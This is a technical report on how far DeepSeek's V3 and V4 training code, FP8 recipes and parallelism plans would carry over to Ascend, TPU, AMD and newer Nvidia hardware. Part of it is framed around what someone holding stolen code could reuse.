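DeepSeek mentions custom PTX instructions in connection with its communication kernels, a small part of the training software. PTX is part of CUDA, and a programmer can write single PTX instructions inside a C++ kernel to control something that C++ does not expose. Using them therefore did not mean that DeepSeek had "bypassed CUDA", as many commentators concluded, or that it no longer needed Nvidia's software, as some inferred.

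The *DeepEP* library depends on Nvidia's hardware and software. Even its second version needs CUDA 12.3 or later, a GPU that supports Hopper's PTX instructions, NVLink within servers, and Nvidia's NCCL. In some places DeepSeek wrote code below CUDA's C++ layer, which tied it more tightly to Nvidia's chips because converters such as HIP work by renaming C++ functions.

### What another chip could use

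The measures in V3 differ greatly in what they would be worth on, say, an Ascend 910 or a TPU.

| Value on another chip | Measures in DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|
| Useless | The 20 SMs and their ten channels; the division of work among groups of 32 threads; custom PTX; tuned chunk sizes |
| Useful as an idea | DualPipe; sending a token once per server and forwarding it there; the cap on servers; avoiding tensor parallelism where links are slow |
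| Independent of hardware | Load balancing among experts; learning rates; optimizer settings; batch-size schedule; predicting two tokens at a time |

The hardware-independent settings are the easiest to take, and DeepSeek has published many of them. The learning rate rises to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps and stays there until the model has trained on 10 trillion tokens. It falls to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ over the next 4.3 trillion, then to 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ near the end. The batch size grows from 3,072 to 15,360 sequences during the first 469 billion tokens.

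DeepSeek's method for balancing load across its experts is also simple to copy. The router adds a small correction to each expert's score when it chooses experts. After every step, the software lowers the correction by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raises it by 0.001 for underused ones. Older methods instead add a penalty to the loss function, and too large a penalty can make the model worse.

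An idea such as DualPipe is worth less without the code. A rival would have to write new communication kernels and run tests to find how to divide its own chip between computing and communicating. If the chip could not do both at once, DualPipe's schedule would help little. But the rival would still save the time DeepSeek spent finding a schedule that worked.

*UEP* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of what it takes to move such an idea to other hardware. DeepSeek's official DeepEP library supports only Nvidia GPUs with Nvidia network cards. When the paper was written, the library could not run on any of Amazon's rented GPU servers that use Amazon's own network cards, even if they had Nvidia GPUs. In DeepEP, the GPU writes commands directly into the network card's control registers, whose layout differs between manufacturers. The library also works correctly only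 if the signal that data has arrived comes after the data, and Amazon's cards do not guarantee that order.

Mao and colleagues kept the design but routed the commands through the server's ordinary processor. The GPU writes a 16-byte command into a queue, and a program on the processor reads it and instructs the network card, using a standard Linux library that works with cards from many makers. The data still travels directly from GPU to GPU. Each message carries extra information that lets the receiving processor hold back a signal until the data it refers to has arrived. On AMD GPUs with Broadcom network cards, this version performed about as well as DeepEP did on Nvidia's hardware. Training DeepSeek-V3 on 16 AMD servers was up to 45% faster with this version than with AMD's own training framework. Programs written for DeepEP could use it without changes.

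This shows that a capable team can rebuild DeepSeek's communication method for other hardware with little or no loss of speed. However, the team included engineers from AMD and Broadcom, had DeepEP's published source code, and was moving between two fairly similar kinds of GPU. *MT DeepEP* documents how Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU maker, also adapted the library to its own chips and links. An Ascend 910 would require more redesign because it has separate cube and vector cores.

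Moving to a newer Nvidia chip also brought problems. The American laboratory Nous Research built DeepEP into torchtitan on a cluster of B200s. The lab's *Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP* reports that the kernels for traffic within a server scaled poorly as Nous spread the experts over more GPUs.

Code this specialised also becomes outdated quickly. DeepSeek rewrote DeepEP for its second version, which needs only 4 to 6 SMs for V3-style training, down from 24, and is at least as fast. Anyone can download the new version, so someone who had stolen the V3 kernels would now have less efficient code than what is publicly available.

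### What changed by DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek's next major model uses less code of this kind. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two versions, Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash with 284 billion. Both have experts, as V3 did, but DeepSeek removed the cap on the number of servers a token may visit, which it had adopted in response to one cluster and kept for one generation of the architecture. It redesigned the parallelism plan to keep training efficient. V4 still uses an adjusted form of DualPipe, and its training framework as a whole builds on V3's.

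DeepSeek also changed how it writes kernels. V4's design would have needed hundreds of small PyTorch operations, most of which DeepSeek replaced with fused kernels written in TileLang. *TileLang* (2025) explains that the language separates the description of a calculation from the commands that control how the chip carries it out, such as those that set the layout of data in memory.

DeepSeek checks these kernels against hand-written CUDA versions and can require the outputs to match bit for bit. The test is strict because computers round after every addition, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 if the computer adds from left to right, but 1,010 if it adds the two 4s first. DeepSeek therefore made TileLang's compiler simplify formulas by the same rules as Nvidia's compiler, and programmers can set the order of additions, so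 any remaining difference points to a fault in the kernel.

Such reference versions would help anyone porting the kernels, since silent errors are among the hardest problems in a port. But *DeepSeek-V4* describes a match with CUDA, and another chip's matrix unit may add numbers in a different order. An engineer working on Ascend would probably have to accept small differences in the results and decide how large a difference is harmless.

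Writing a kernel in TileLang does not by itself make it portable. DeepSeek has published a collection of its TileLang kernels, and BestHub's *DeepSeek Quietly Open‑Sources TileKernels to Push GPU Performance to Its Limits* notes that they require Hopper-class GPUs. Each kernel comes with a plain PyTorch version of the same calculation, which is slower but would be much easier to run on other hardware. V4 relies on DeepGEMM for its matrix multiplications, and DeepGEMM is written for Nvidia's chips. When AMD set up training of V4-Flash on its MI355X GPUs, most of the engineering went into kernels that made an already working model run fast.

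The clearest step away from a single chip is V4's new method for exchanging tokens between experts. DeepSeek found that within one of V4's expert layers, communication takes less time in total than computation, so it should be possible to hide all of it. The new method puts the dispatch, the experts' two matrix multiplications and the combine into one kernel, and divides the experts into small groups called waves:

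1. The tokens for the first wave arrive.
2. The chip computes the first wave while the tokens for the second are on their way.
3. The chip computes the second wave while it sends back the first wave's results and receives the tokens for the third, and so on.

In V3, DualPipe needed a second micro-batch to compute on during an exchange. The waves let computation overlap with the exchange within a single layer and micro-batch, which is especially useful when batches are small.

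DeepSeek reports that it validated the method on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Compared with good versions that do not fuse the steps, the method was 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast in general inference and up to 1.96 times as fast in work where delays matter most, including reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model generates many answers and learns from their scores. The paper does not give separate speed-ups for the two kinds of chip, so the Ascend version may have gained less than the Nvidia one. The figures also do not cover the main stage of training, in which large batches already keep the chips busy.

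DeepSeek released only the CUDA version of this kernel, under the name MegaMoE. A rival with Ascend chips and only the public code would have to write its own Ascend version from the description, while someone who stole DeepSeek's internal code might find that version already written.

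## Does a training recipe survive a change of number format?

DeepSeek-V3's learning rates and batch sizes are not specific to any chip. However, DeepSeek used them in a run that did most of its arithmetic in 8-bit floating point, which many accelerators do not support in hardware. The number format determines the range and precision of the values a chip can represent. When the format changes, the same settings can produce a slightly different model, or a run that fails after weeks of training.

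### How the formats store a number

A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent that gives its size as a power of two, and a mantissa that gives its leading digits. More exponent bits widen the range, and more mantissa bits make the steps between neighbouring numbers smaller.

*Ascend HiFloat8 Format for Deep Learning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces how AI moved to shorter formats. Google made BF16 by dropping the last 16 bits of the standard 32-bit format, FP32, which kept the range but left only 7 mantissa bits. FP16 has finer steps than BF16 but a much narrower range. FP8 has two variants, E4M3 and E5M2, named for their numbers of exponent and mantissa bits. The usual scheme uses E4M3 for weights and activations (the intermediate results passed between layers) and E5M2 for gradients, which need more range.

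Huawei designed HiFloat8, or HiF8, to replace both variants. Each number starts with a short code that sets how many of the remaining bits belong to the exponent. Numbers between 1/8 and 16 have three mantissa bits. Larger and smaller numbers have two or one, and the smallest have none.

| Format | Exponent and mantissa bits | Positive range | 5.3 becomes | 1,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 and 7 | About 10⁻³⁸ to 10³⁸ | 5.3125 | 1,000 |
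| FP16 | 5 and 10 | 0.00000006 to 65,504 | 5.301 | 1,000 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 4 and 3 | 0.002 to 448 | 5.5 | Too large |
| FP8 E5M2 | 5 and 2 | 0.000015 to 57,344 | 5 | 1,024 |
| HiF8 | Variable | 0.0000002 to 32,768 | 5.5 | 1,024 |

Block-scaled formats represent numbers more accurately with few bits by giving each small group of numbers a shared multiplier. In MXFP8, 32 FP8 numbers share a scale that is a power of two, so a block of tiny numbers can be as precise as a block of large ones. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 numbers, each stored as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a sign. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) describes Huawei's 4-bit format, whose stored values go up to 1.75 in steps of 0.25. Its blocks hold 64 numbers, with one main scale and extra bits that can double the scale for groups of eight and of four. Including the scales, both 4-bit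 formats take about 4.5 bits per number.

### Which chips calculate in which formats

| Accelerator | BF16 | FP8 | MXFP8 | HiF8 | 4-bit floating point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H800 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AMD MI300 | Yes | Yes, encoded differently | No | No | No |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

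Huawei's papers confirm the entry for the 910C. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) lists FP16, BF16 and INT8 (8-bit whole numbers). *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) says the chip has no native FP8, so Huawei converted DeepSeek's models to INT8 before offering them to customers.

The Ascend 950 closes most of this gap. In the Huawei keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) promised support for FP8, MXFP8, HiF8 and the 4-bit MXFP4, with 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip in the 8-bit formats. Huawei's programming guide *Matmul usage* confirms that both versions of the 950 multiply matrices in E4M3, E5M2 and HiF8. Huawei lists a server with eight of the chips at 6.43 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8 bits and 3.40 × 10¹⁵ in 16 bits. That is about 0.8 × 10¹⁵ per chip in 8 bits, a fifth less than the keynote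 figure. According to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026), Huawei planned to rent out clusters of these chips in China from 30 September 2026 and abroad from 30 November.

Number formats with the same name can differ between chips. AMD's *Data types and precision support* warns that the MI300 encodes E4M3 and E5M2 differently from the H100. The MI300 uses a different exponent offset, so if it were given an H100's E4M3 data without conversion, the program would not crash but would read almost every number as half its true value.

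### DeepSeek-V3's 8-bit recipe

Each linear layer of a model needs three matrix multiplications per training step, one for the prediction and two for the gradients. DeepSeek ran all three in FP8, which in theory doubles their speed compared with BF16. It kept attention, the router, normalisation and the model's first and last layers in BF16 or FP32, because they are sensitive to rounding or take little compute.

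The main difficulty with FP8 is its narrow range. Software usually scales a whole matrix so that its largest entry becomes 448, the largest number in E4M3. A single outlier can then cause small entries to round to zero. If a matrix already contains a 448, for example, the scale is 1, and an entry of 0.0005 is lost. DeepSeek gave each group of 128 neighbouring activations and each 128 × 128 block of weights its own scale. If the largest number in a group is 0.0448, the software multiplies the group by 10,000, and 0.0005 becomes 5, which E4M3 stores exactly. These small groups let DeepSeek use the more precise E4M3 for gradients too.

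DeepSeek also had to correct for a fault in the hardware. Chips normally keep the running sums of a matrix multiplication in FP32, but DeepSeek found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up FP8 products. With 14 bits, a sum above 8,192 can only grow in steps of 1, and because the chip cuts off the remainder instead of rounding, adding 0.9 changes nothing. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 random products, the largest error was nearly 2%.

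The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a solution that moves the partial sum out of the tensor cores after every 128 products and adds it to a total in FP32. The ordinary arithmetic units that do this also apply the scales for each group of values. The correction adds little time because the H800 can run two groups of threads at once, so one multiplies while the other moves its sums.

DeepSeek tested the recipe by training two models in both FP8 and BF16, one with 16 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and one with 230 billion parameters on about 0.9 trillion tokens. The loss differed by less than 0.25% between the two formats, which DeepSeek considers within the normal variation between runs. It did not train the full 671-billion-parameter model in BF16, so the gap at that size is unknown.

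In another test, a small change to the scaling made training fail. DeepSeek scaled the gradients of activations in 128 × 128 blocks, as it did the weights, which would have simplified the code. The 16-billion-parameter model diverged (its loss stopped improving and rose) in a run of around 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek suspects that some tokens have far larger gradients than others, so scaling many tokens together in one block works badly.

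*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) takes the special kernels in V3 as evidence that earlier FP8 methods were not stable enough to be worth using. It also warns that a new method may suit only the architectures and settings its developers tested. A thief who changed V3's architecture as well as the chip would have to repeat the comparison with BF16.

### The same recipe without FP8

On an Ascend 910C, the obvious substitute for FP8 is BF16, which makes much of V3's 8-bit code unnecessary but takes more space to store the data.

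| In DeepSeek-V3 | With BF16 instead |
|---|---|
| Multiply matrices in FP8 | Multiply in BF16, at half the peak rate on a chip that has both |
| Scale small groups of numbers | Not needed, because BF16 has enough range |
| Move sums to FP32 after 128 products | Not needed on Ascend, which keeps sums in 32 bits |
| Store activations in FP8 | 59 MB instead of 29 MB for 4,096 tokens with 7,168 numbers each |
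| Send tokens to experts in FP8 and return results in BF16 | 4 bytes per number for the round trip instead of 3 |
| Use an FP8 copy of the weights for multiplication | 1,342 GB instead of 671 GB across the cluster |

Activations cause most of the practical difficulty because each chip stores many such matrices for every layer it holds. The parameters add less memory than the last row suggests, because V3 already uses 12 bytes per parameter to store the master weights and gradients in FP32 and the optimizer's two running averages in BF16. Storing the copy used for multiplication in BF16 instead of FP8 raises the total from 13 bytes to 14.

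Other FP8 recipes would lose more if the number format changed. *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes FP8-LM, which cuts memory from 16 bytes per parameter to 6. For a model of V3's size, going back to 16 bytes would raise memory from 4.0 TB to 10.7 TB.

A chip can also store numbers in a format it cannot calculate in. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek-V4-Pro* describes this on Nvidia's H20, which has no 4-bit arithmetic. The software keeps the expert weights in MXFP4 to save memory and multiplies them with FP8 activations. An engineer could similarly store activations in 8 bits on a 910C and expand them to BF16 before use, though the conversion would take time.

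INT8 would give the 910C true 8-bit multiplication, but its values are evenly spaced, so it represents a mix of very large and very small numbers poorly. Huawei's INT8 versions of DeepSeek's models are little help with INT8 training, because Huawei converted them after they were trained. V3's scaling method would also be slow on this chip, which would have to send partial sums through main memory to the vector cores after every 128 products.

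DeepSeek compared training in FP8 and BF16 and found almost the same loss, so someone moving V3's recipe from FP8 to BF16 could probably keep its learning rates. Moving a recipe from BF16 to FP8 is harder in one respect, because the engineer has to work out which parts can tolerate the lower precision.

A thief with Ascend 950s could keep E4M3 and V3's scales. Switching to HiF8 would require different scales, even though both formats have 8 bits. V3 scales the largest number in each group to 448, which HiF8 would round to 512 because it has only one mantissa bit at that magnitude. If the software scaled the largest number to about 15 instead, HiF8 would store it with three mantissa bits. *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* (2026) identifies the coarse steps away from the centre of HiF8's range as a weakness for compressing weights.

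Even the rounding rule can affect accuracy. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, simple rounding to HiF8 worked for almost all networks, but a small image-recognition model finished 1.67% less accurate than in FP32. A partly random rounding rule for the gradients brought its accuracy close to the FP32 result.

### One model on five kinds of accelerator

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, is one of the most detailed published accounts of moving a large training run between chips. It describes how Ant's Ling team trained Ling-Plus, a mixture-of-experts model with 290 billion parameters, on 9 trillion tokens using five kinds of accelerator. Only two of the five support FP8. Ant labels the five A to E without naming them, but D's peak rate and memory match those of an H100 or H800, and A's are close to those of an Ascend 910B.

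Before the move, the team checked that basic operations and exchanges between chips gave the same results on each platform, apart from small rounding differences. The checks passed, but once large-scale training began, the loss developed differently on the new platform.

The team compared the training frameworks piece by piece. It tried to remove every difference, however small, because otherwise it could not have told which one was causing the problem. It started with the forward pass, checking matrix multiplication, attention and the router, and found differences in tensor parallelism and in the extra loss term that balances the experts, along with errors in some communication operations. Once the forward passes agreed, it checked the backward pass and found errors in the gradients, particularly in the router. Many of these faults looked negligible in a test of a single component and mattered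 only because training repeated them over many steps.

After the repairs, versions of Ling-Plus from devices A and D scored almost the same. They got 82.33% and 82.52% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 94.47% and 94.16% on a set of school mathematics problems. The largest gap, 33.33% against 26.67%, was a difference of two answers on a mathematics competition with 30 questions. Because Ant spread the pre-training over several kinds of hardware, these were probably not two completely separate runs. The scores are good evidence that a careful port can preserve a model's quality, but they do not show that the port produces the same model.

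Ant estimates that training on a trillion tokens costs 6.35 million yuan on device D and 5.08 million on lower-specification hardware, a saving of 20%. These figures cover computing but not engineers' time. If the cheaper hardware was device A, these prices imply an MFU of roughly 18%, compared with 21% on device D. The port would then have lost some efficiency but still saved money, because device A costs only about a quarter as much per hour.

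### When the two halves of reinforcement learning disagree

Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to small numerical differences because it usually runs the same model in two programs. An inference engine, built for speed, generates the answers. A training engine then recalculates the probability of every token in them and computes the gradients. The method assumes that both engines give the same probabilities, but they give slightly different ones even with identical weights, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The model therefore learns from answers that, by the training engine's calculation, came from a slightly different model.

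The causes are mostly details that change when code is ported. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) points to the order of additions, the number formats and the way kernels combine operations. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) adds that two programs can use the same format and still produce different results because they round at different points in the calculation.

Small differences in token probabilities compound over a long answer. If the training engine gives every token a probability 0.1% higher than the inference engine does, it makes a 1,000-token answer 2.7 times as likely (1.001¹⁰⁰⁰). Real differences go both ways and partly cancel, but they can still make training collapse. Mixture-of-experts models are affected more, because a tiny change in a router's scores can send a token to a different expert.

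Researchers have several remedies:

- Importance sampling multiplies each token's effect on training by the ratio of its two probabilities, usually with a limit on extreme values.
- Router replay records which experts each token used during generation and makes the training engine use the same ones. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes both this and importance sampling.
- More precise formats shrink the mismatch itself. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025), it was about 24 times smaller over whole answers with FP16 than with BF16. FP16's narrow range means that the software usually has to scale up the loss to keep small gradients from becoming zero.
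- Matching kernels remove the mismatch at its source. *DeepSeek-V4* reports kernels that give bit-for-bit reproducible results across training and inference.

The kernels are the hardest of these to reuse, because a thief would have to rewrite them for both engines and make their outputs match. The other three need little or no chip-specific code, though the limits in importance sampling may need retuning for a larger mismatch. An engineer can measure the mismatch before starting a long run, since *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the part caused by numerical differences stays roughly constant during training.

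### What transfers, and how errors stay hidden

The parts of a recipe that are text or whole numbers, such as the data mixture, the number of layers and the batch size, transfer exactly. Learning rates and optimizer settings usually carry over when precision stays the same or increases, but they need a test run when it falls. Scaling factors, rounding rules and the list of operations kept in higher precision are specific to a format and chip, so an engineer has to choose them again. Even then, the final weights will not match the original weights bit for bit.

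A crash leaves the engineer with an error message and an intact checkpoint, but a silent numerical error gives no signal and may damage every checkpoint saved after it. At V3's rate, training on 300 billion tokens, as in DeepSeek's failed test, would take about 55,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $110,000. A sudden rise in the loss can also have several causes. Ant's team traced such spikes to particular combinations of data and optimizer state and to faulty chips, and a badly ported kernel could look much the same. Even an experienced laboratory can miss such errors, as Anthropic's 2025 account of faults across its hardware platforms illustrates.

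To find a silent error, an engineer needs correct results for comparison. The original laboratory can run the same batch on its old and new chips and compare the results layer by layer. A thief without Nvidia GPUs could run a small version of the model in FP32 on ordinary processors, which would expose many faulty kernels but not errors that appear only at scale. The victim's training logs could be more useful than its kernels for finding those errors, because the logs show how the loss changed during the original run.

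## What has to be planned again when the network between the chips changes?

Even after the kernels give correct results on a new chip, the software has to divide the model among thousands of them. The best division depends on how fast the chips can exchange data. A slower NVLink was enough to make DeepSeek avoid the tensor parallelism that Meta had used. Someone who moves stolen code from Nvidia GPUs to TPUs or Ascend chips also has to plan for a different network layout.

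### What each kind of parallelism sends

In data parallelism, groups of chips process different text and add up their gradients once per training step. The amount of data they send depends on the number of parameters, not on how many tokens they process. In the fully sharded version, every chip also has to fetch each layer's parameters before using them.

Tensor parallelism leaves each chip with partial results, which the chips usually combine twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Pipeline parallelism needs much less traffic, because a chip passes on results only at the end of its stage. Expert parallelism sends every token to its experts and back in each layer that contains experts. Any chip may have to send data to any other, a pattern called all-to-all.

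A model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how much the amounts differ. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, each of the model's 61 layers takes 7,168 numbers per token as input and uses 6 of 384 experts for each token. Suppose 64 chips split the experts evenly, so each chip holds six per layer, and each chip processes 4,096 tokens at a time.

| Parallelism | What a chip sends | How often | Amount in the example |
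|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients for its parameters | Once per step | 0.8 GB per layer, in 16 bits |
| Tensor | Partial results for every token | About four times per layer | At least 59 MB each time |
| Pipeline | Finished results for every token | Once per stage in each direction | 59 MB |
| Expert | Tokens to their experts, and results back | In every layer, forward and backward | 528 MB in the forward pass |

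V4 sends more data between pipeline stages because the stream it carries from layer to layer is four times as wide. DeepSeek had to adjust its DualPipe schedule for the extra traffic. A new model design can therefore require a new plan even on the same cluster.

Fully sharded data parallelism alone would be the simplest plan, but it suits mixture-of-experts models badly. A 16-bit parameter takes 2 bytes to fetch and 2 operations per token to use, so the fetch takes less time than the computation only if each chip has enough tokens to work on. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026), a set of notes on a textbook chapter, puts the minimum at about 2,500 tokens per H100, compared with about 850 on a TPU. In a mixture of experts, each token uses only a few of the parameters, so the minimum is multiplied by the ratio of all experts to active ones. For V4-Pro this ratio is 384 ÷ 6 = 64,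 which gives about 160,000 tokens per H100. Even V4-Pro's largest batch, 94.4 million tokens, would be enough for only about 600 GPUs.

### Three kinds of network

In a typical H100 cluster, each GPU can send 450 GB per second over NVLink within its server and about 50 GB per second to other servers over InfiniBand or Ethernet. Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 extends NVLink to a rack of 72 GPUs and doubles its speed to 900 GB per second, while the network between racks still provides about 50 GB per second per GPU. Real transfers are slower. According to the notes, an H100 reaches about 370 GB per second over NVLink when summing very large arrays, and only about 150 GB per second for arrays of 58 MB.

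Google connects its TPUs in a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each chip has links to six neighbours and the ends of each row join up. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists a bandwidth of 1,200 GB per second per chip, counting both directions, and up to 9,216 chips in one torus. That is 100 GB per second outwards on each of the six links. *Fuse-All MoE Inference Kernel with Load Balancing on TPUs* (2026) warns that a chip's total bandwidth is not guaranteed to any one destination. Data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between and uses bandwidth on every link along the way.

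A torus slows down all-to-all traffic, because data for distant chips has to pass through the chips in between. This matters little when chips exchange data with their neighbours, as they can in data or tensor parallelism. In a torus of 4 × 4 × 4 chips, data crosses three links on average, which leaves each chip about 600 ÷ 3 = 200 GB per second for its own traffic. In one of 8 × 8 × 8 chips, data crosses six links on average, which leaves about 100 GB per second. Google's new inference system uses a different layout. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) calculate in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that data needs at most seven hops to cross it, but may need 16 to cross a torus of 1,024 chips. Google's new training system keeps the torus and doubles the speed of its links.

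Huawei's CloudMatrix384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips through switches to one fast network. *StrataCL* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives its speed as nearly 400 GB per second. Huawei's *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports that bandwidth drops by less than 3% when data leaves a server. Hu and colleagues, several of whom work at Huawei, measured a larger drop, from 170 to 150 GB per second. Their measurements seem to be for one of the two dies in each chip; if so, a whole chip would reach about 300 GB per second between servers. By either paper's figures, crossing between servers slows data far less than in an H100 cluster. Speed drops sharply at the edge of the 384-chip system, where data moves onto a separate, much slower network.

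### One layer on each network

Each expert in V4-Pro has three matrices of 7,168 × 3,072 entries. Every entry requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so one expert needs 132 million operations per token and six experts need 793 million. As in V3, the round trip to an expert takes 3 bytes per number, one going out and two coming back. Each token has 7,168 numbers, so it takes 21,504 bytes for one expert and 129,024 bytes for all six. For 4,096 tokens, each chip sends 528 MB and performs 3.2 × 10¹² operations.

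The Ascend 910C does not support FP8, so it needs 16 bits in both directions, which raises the traffic to 705 MB. Its peak BF16 rate is probably about 0.75 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, half the 8-bit rate that Huawei's serving results imply. The other chips in the table compute in FP8.

| 64 chips sharing the experts of one layer | Bandwidth per chip for this exchange | Time to exchange data | Time to compute at peak rate |
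|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100 servers | 50 GB/s | 9.2 ms | 1.6 ms |
| One GB200 NVL72 rack | 900 GB/s | 0.6 ms | 0.7 ms |
| TPU7x, 4 × 4 × 4 torus | About 200 GB/s | 2.6 ms | 0.7 ms |
| Part of a CloudMatrix384 | 400 GB/s | 1.8 ms | 4.3 ms |

On the H100 servers, an eighth of the traffic stays inside a server, and the time shown is for the rest. The CloudMatrix384 hides the exchange behind the computation best, but partly because its chips compute slowly. All these times assume perfect efficiency and an even load across the experts.

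*DeepSeek-V4* gives a general rule for when computation can hide the exchange completely. If C is a chip's peak number of operations per second and B its bandwidth in bytes per second, the computation takes (operations ÷ C) seconds and the exchange takes (bytes ÷ B) seconds. The exchange is no longer than the computation if

C ÷ B ≤ operations ÷ bytes

For one token and one expert, with h numbers per token and matrices of h × d entries, the right-hand side is

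6 × h × d ÷ (3 × h) = 2 × d = 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 operations per byte

Token size cancels out, so only the expert's width matters. Each GB per second of bandwidth is enough for about 6.1 × 10¹² operations per second, and DeepSeek advises chip makers that more bandwidth than this brings little benefit.

The ratio C ÷ B is about 5,000 for the GB200 rack, 23,000 for the TPU cube and 40,000 for H100s that communicate between servers. Only the GB200 rack is within the limit. With 16-bit traffic in both directions, the limit falls to 4,608, but the Ascend chip is still within it, with a ratio of about 1,900, or 2,500 at the measured bandwidth.

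The rule covers the experts' forward pass. The backward pass requires roughly twice the arithmetic for similar traffic, so its limit is about twice as high. The chips can also compute attention while data is in transit, as in DualPipe. The model can therefore still train efficiently on a network that doesn't satisfy the rule, but only with a more elaborate schedule.

### How the best plan changes

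With H100 servers, the main aim is to keep traffic off the slow network between servers. Many systems lack V3's method of sending a token only once to each server that needs it, as *X-MoE* (2025) points out. If the router chose experts at random, this method would cut the example's traffic between servers by about a quarter. The exchange would still take almost 7 ms, so the plan would also have to overlap it with other work or limit how many servers each token can be sent to, as V3 does.

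Another option is to keep each layer's experts within one server. The exchange would take about 1 ms over NVLink, less time than the computation. But each GPU would then hold 48 experts per layer, or 3.2 billion parameters. At the 13 bytes per parameter that V3 used, they would take up 41 GB, so an 80 GB GPU could hold only one layer and the pipeline would need 61 stages. With 128 micro-batches and a standard schedule, the GPUs would be idle 32% of the time, compared with 10% for 16 stages. Spreading the optimizer's data over more GPUs would free some memory and allow a shorter pipeline.

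A GB200 rack makes most of this unnecessary. The group of 64 GPUs fits inside the rack, with eight left over, and pipeline or data parallelism can divide the work between racks. NVIDIA's *Scaling Large MoE Models with Wide Expert Parallelism on NVL72* also says the rack's fast links make it practical to spread experts over many GPUs, though it is about inference, not training.

On a torus, a planner also has to decide where in the grid to place each group of chips. If the 64 chips were a block inside a larger torus, the ends of their rows would no longer connect, and the bandwidth for the exchange would halve unless it also used links from neighbouring chips outside the block. It would often be better to give expert parallelism whole rings of chips along one or two axes and use the third axis for data parallelism, which mostly involves communication between adjacent chips.

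The CloudMatrix384 leaves the most freedom in planning. It happens to have one chip for each of V4-Pro's 384 experts, so a plan could spread a layer's experts over the whole system. Huawei did something similar when it served DeepSeek-R1, an earlier model with the same design as V3. During text generation, DeepSeek spreads the experts over 144 H800s, while Huawei spread them over 320 dies in 160 chips. This shows that Huawei did not simply copy DeepSeek's plan, although training is a different job with larger batches.

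### What changes in the code

Much of this work is changing numbers. In torchtitan, an engineer sets the size of each kind of group in a configuration file. A rival with fewer chips can run fewer copies of the model and process more micro-batches before each update. This keeps the batch size the same, so the learning rate can stay the same too.

*How To Scale Your Model* describes two styles of JAX code. With `jit`, the programmer states how to split a function's inputs and outputs, and the compiler works out the communication. This code needs only new settings for a new network, though it may not run at the best speed. With `shard_map`, the programmer writes the communication explicitly, so the code may need rewriting if the programmer chose the exchanges for a particular network.

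| Change of plan | Work for the engineer |
|---|---|
| More or fewer data-parallel copies | New settings |
| Larger tensor or expert groups | New settings, if the communication library handles large groups well |
| Other positions for the groups on a torus | A new mapping of groups to axes |
| More pipeline stages | New settings for a standard schedule; new code for one tuned by hand, such as DualPipe |
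| One copy of each token per server | New communication code |
| Exchange and computation in a single kernel | A new kernel for each kind of chip |

Some hand-written code depends on the model and hardly at all on the network. V4's attention compresses short runs of neighbouring tokens, and when several chips share a long text, a run can begin on one chip and end on the next. DeepSeek therefore has each chip pass its last few entries to the next chip before compressing. Any cluster that splits V4's texts this way needs this step, so a thief could probably keep the code for it.

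The communication library also has to suit the network, even if the code that calls it stays the same. Chips can share data by passing it around a ring in many small steps, or each chip can send to all the others at once, which is called full mesh. Hu and colleagues found that on the CloudMatrix384, full mesh was up to 4.5 times as fast for small messages, while the ring was better above 16 MB. Using the network's full bandwidth took 24 of the 48 vector cores on each die, which slows any computation that runs at the same time. Their new library moved more of the copying to a separate transfer engine and avoided unnecessary copies, which cut the time per training step of a language model by a factor of up to 1.4. A rival would normally get such a library from the chip maker, so the stolen code would need little change to use it.

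### Saved checkpoints

A large run saves its checkpoint in pieces, and each piece usually matches what one chip held. If 64 chips split a matrix into a 16 × 4 grid of blocks and the next run uses 32 chips in an 8 × 4 grid, each new chip needs the contents of two old blocks. The software also has to rearrange the optimizer's data in the same way. This matters to a thief who takes a checkpoint along with the code, and to anyone whose cluster changes size during a run.

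Universal Checkpointing, which Microsoft's DeepSpeed team introduced in 2024, solved this by converting a checkpoint into a common form that stores each parameter whole. A later run can then divide the parameters in any way it needs. *Orbax* (2026) describes how Google's checkpoint library for JAX does a similar job by reading only the parts of the stored arrays that each chip needs. The library can also save the arrays in smaller chunks, so that a new layout is more likely to line up with the chunk boundaries.

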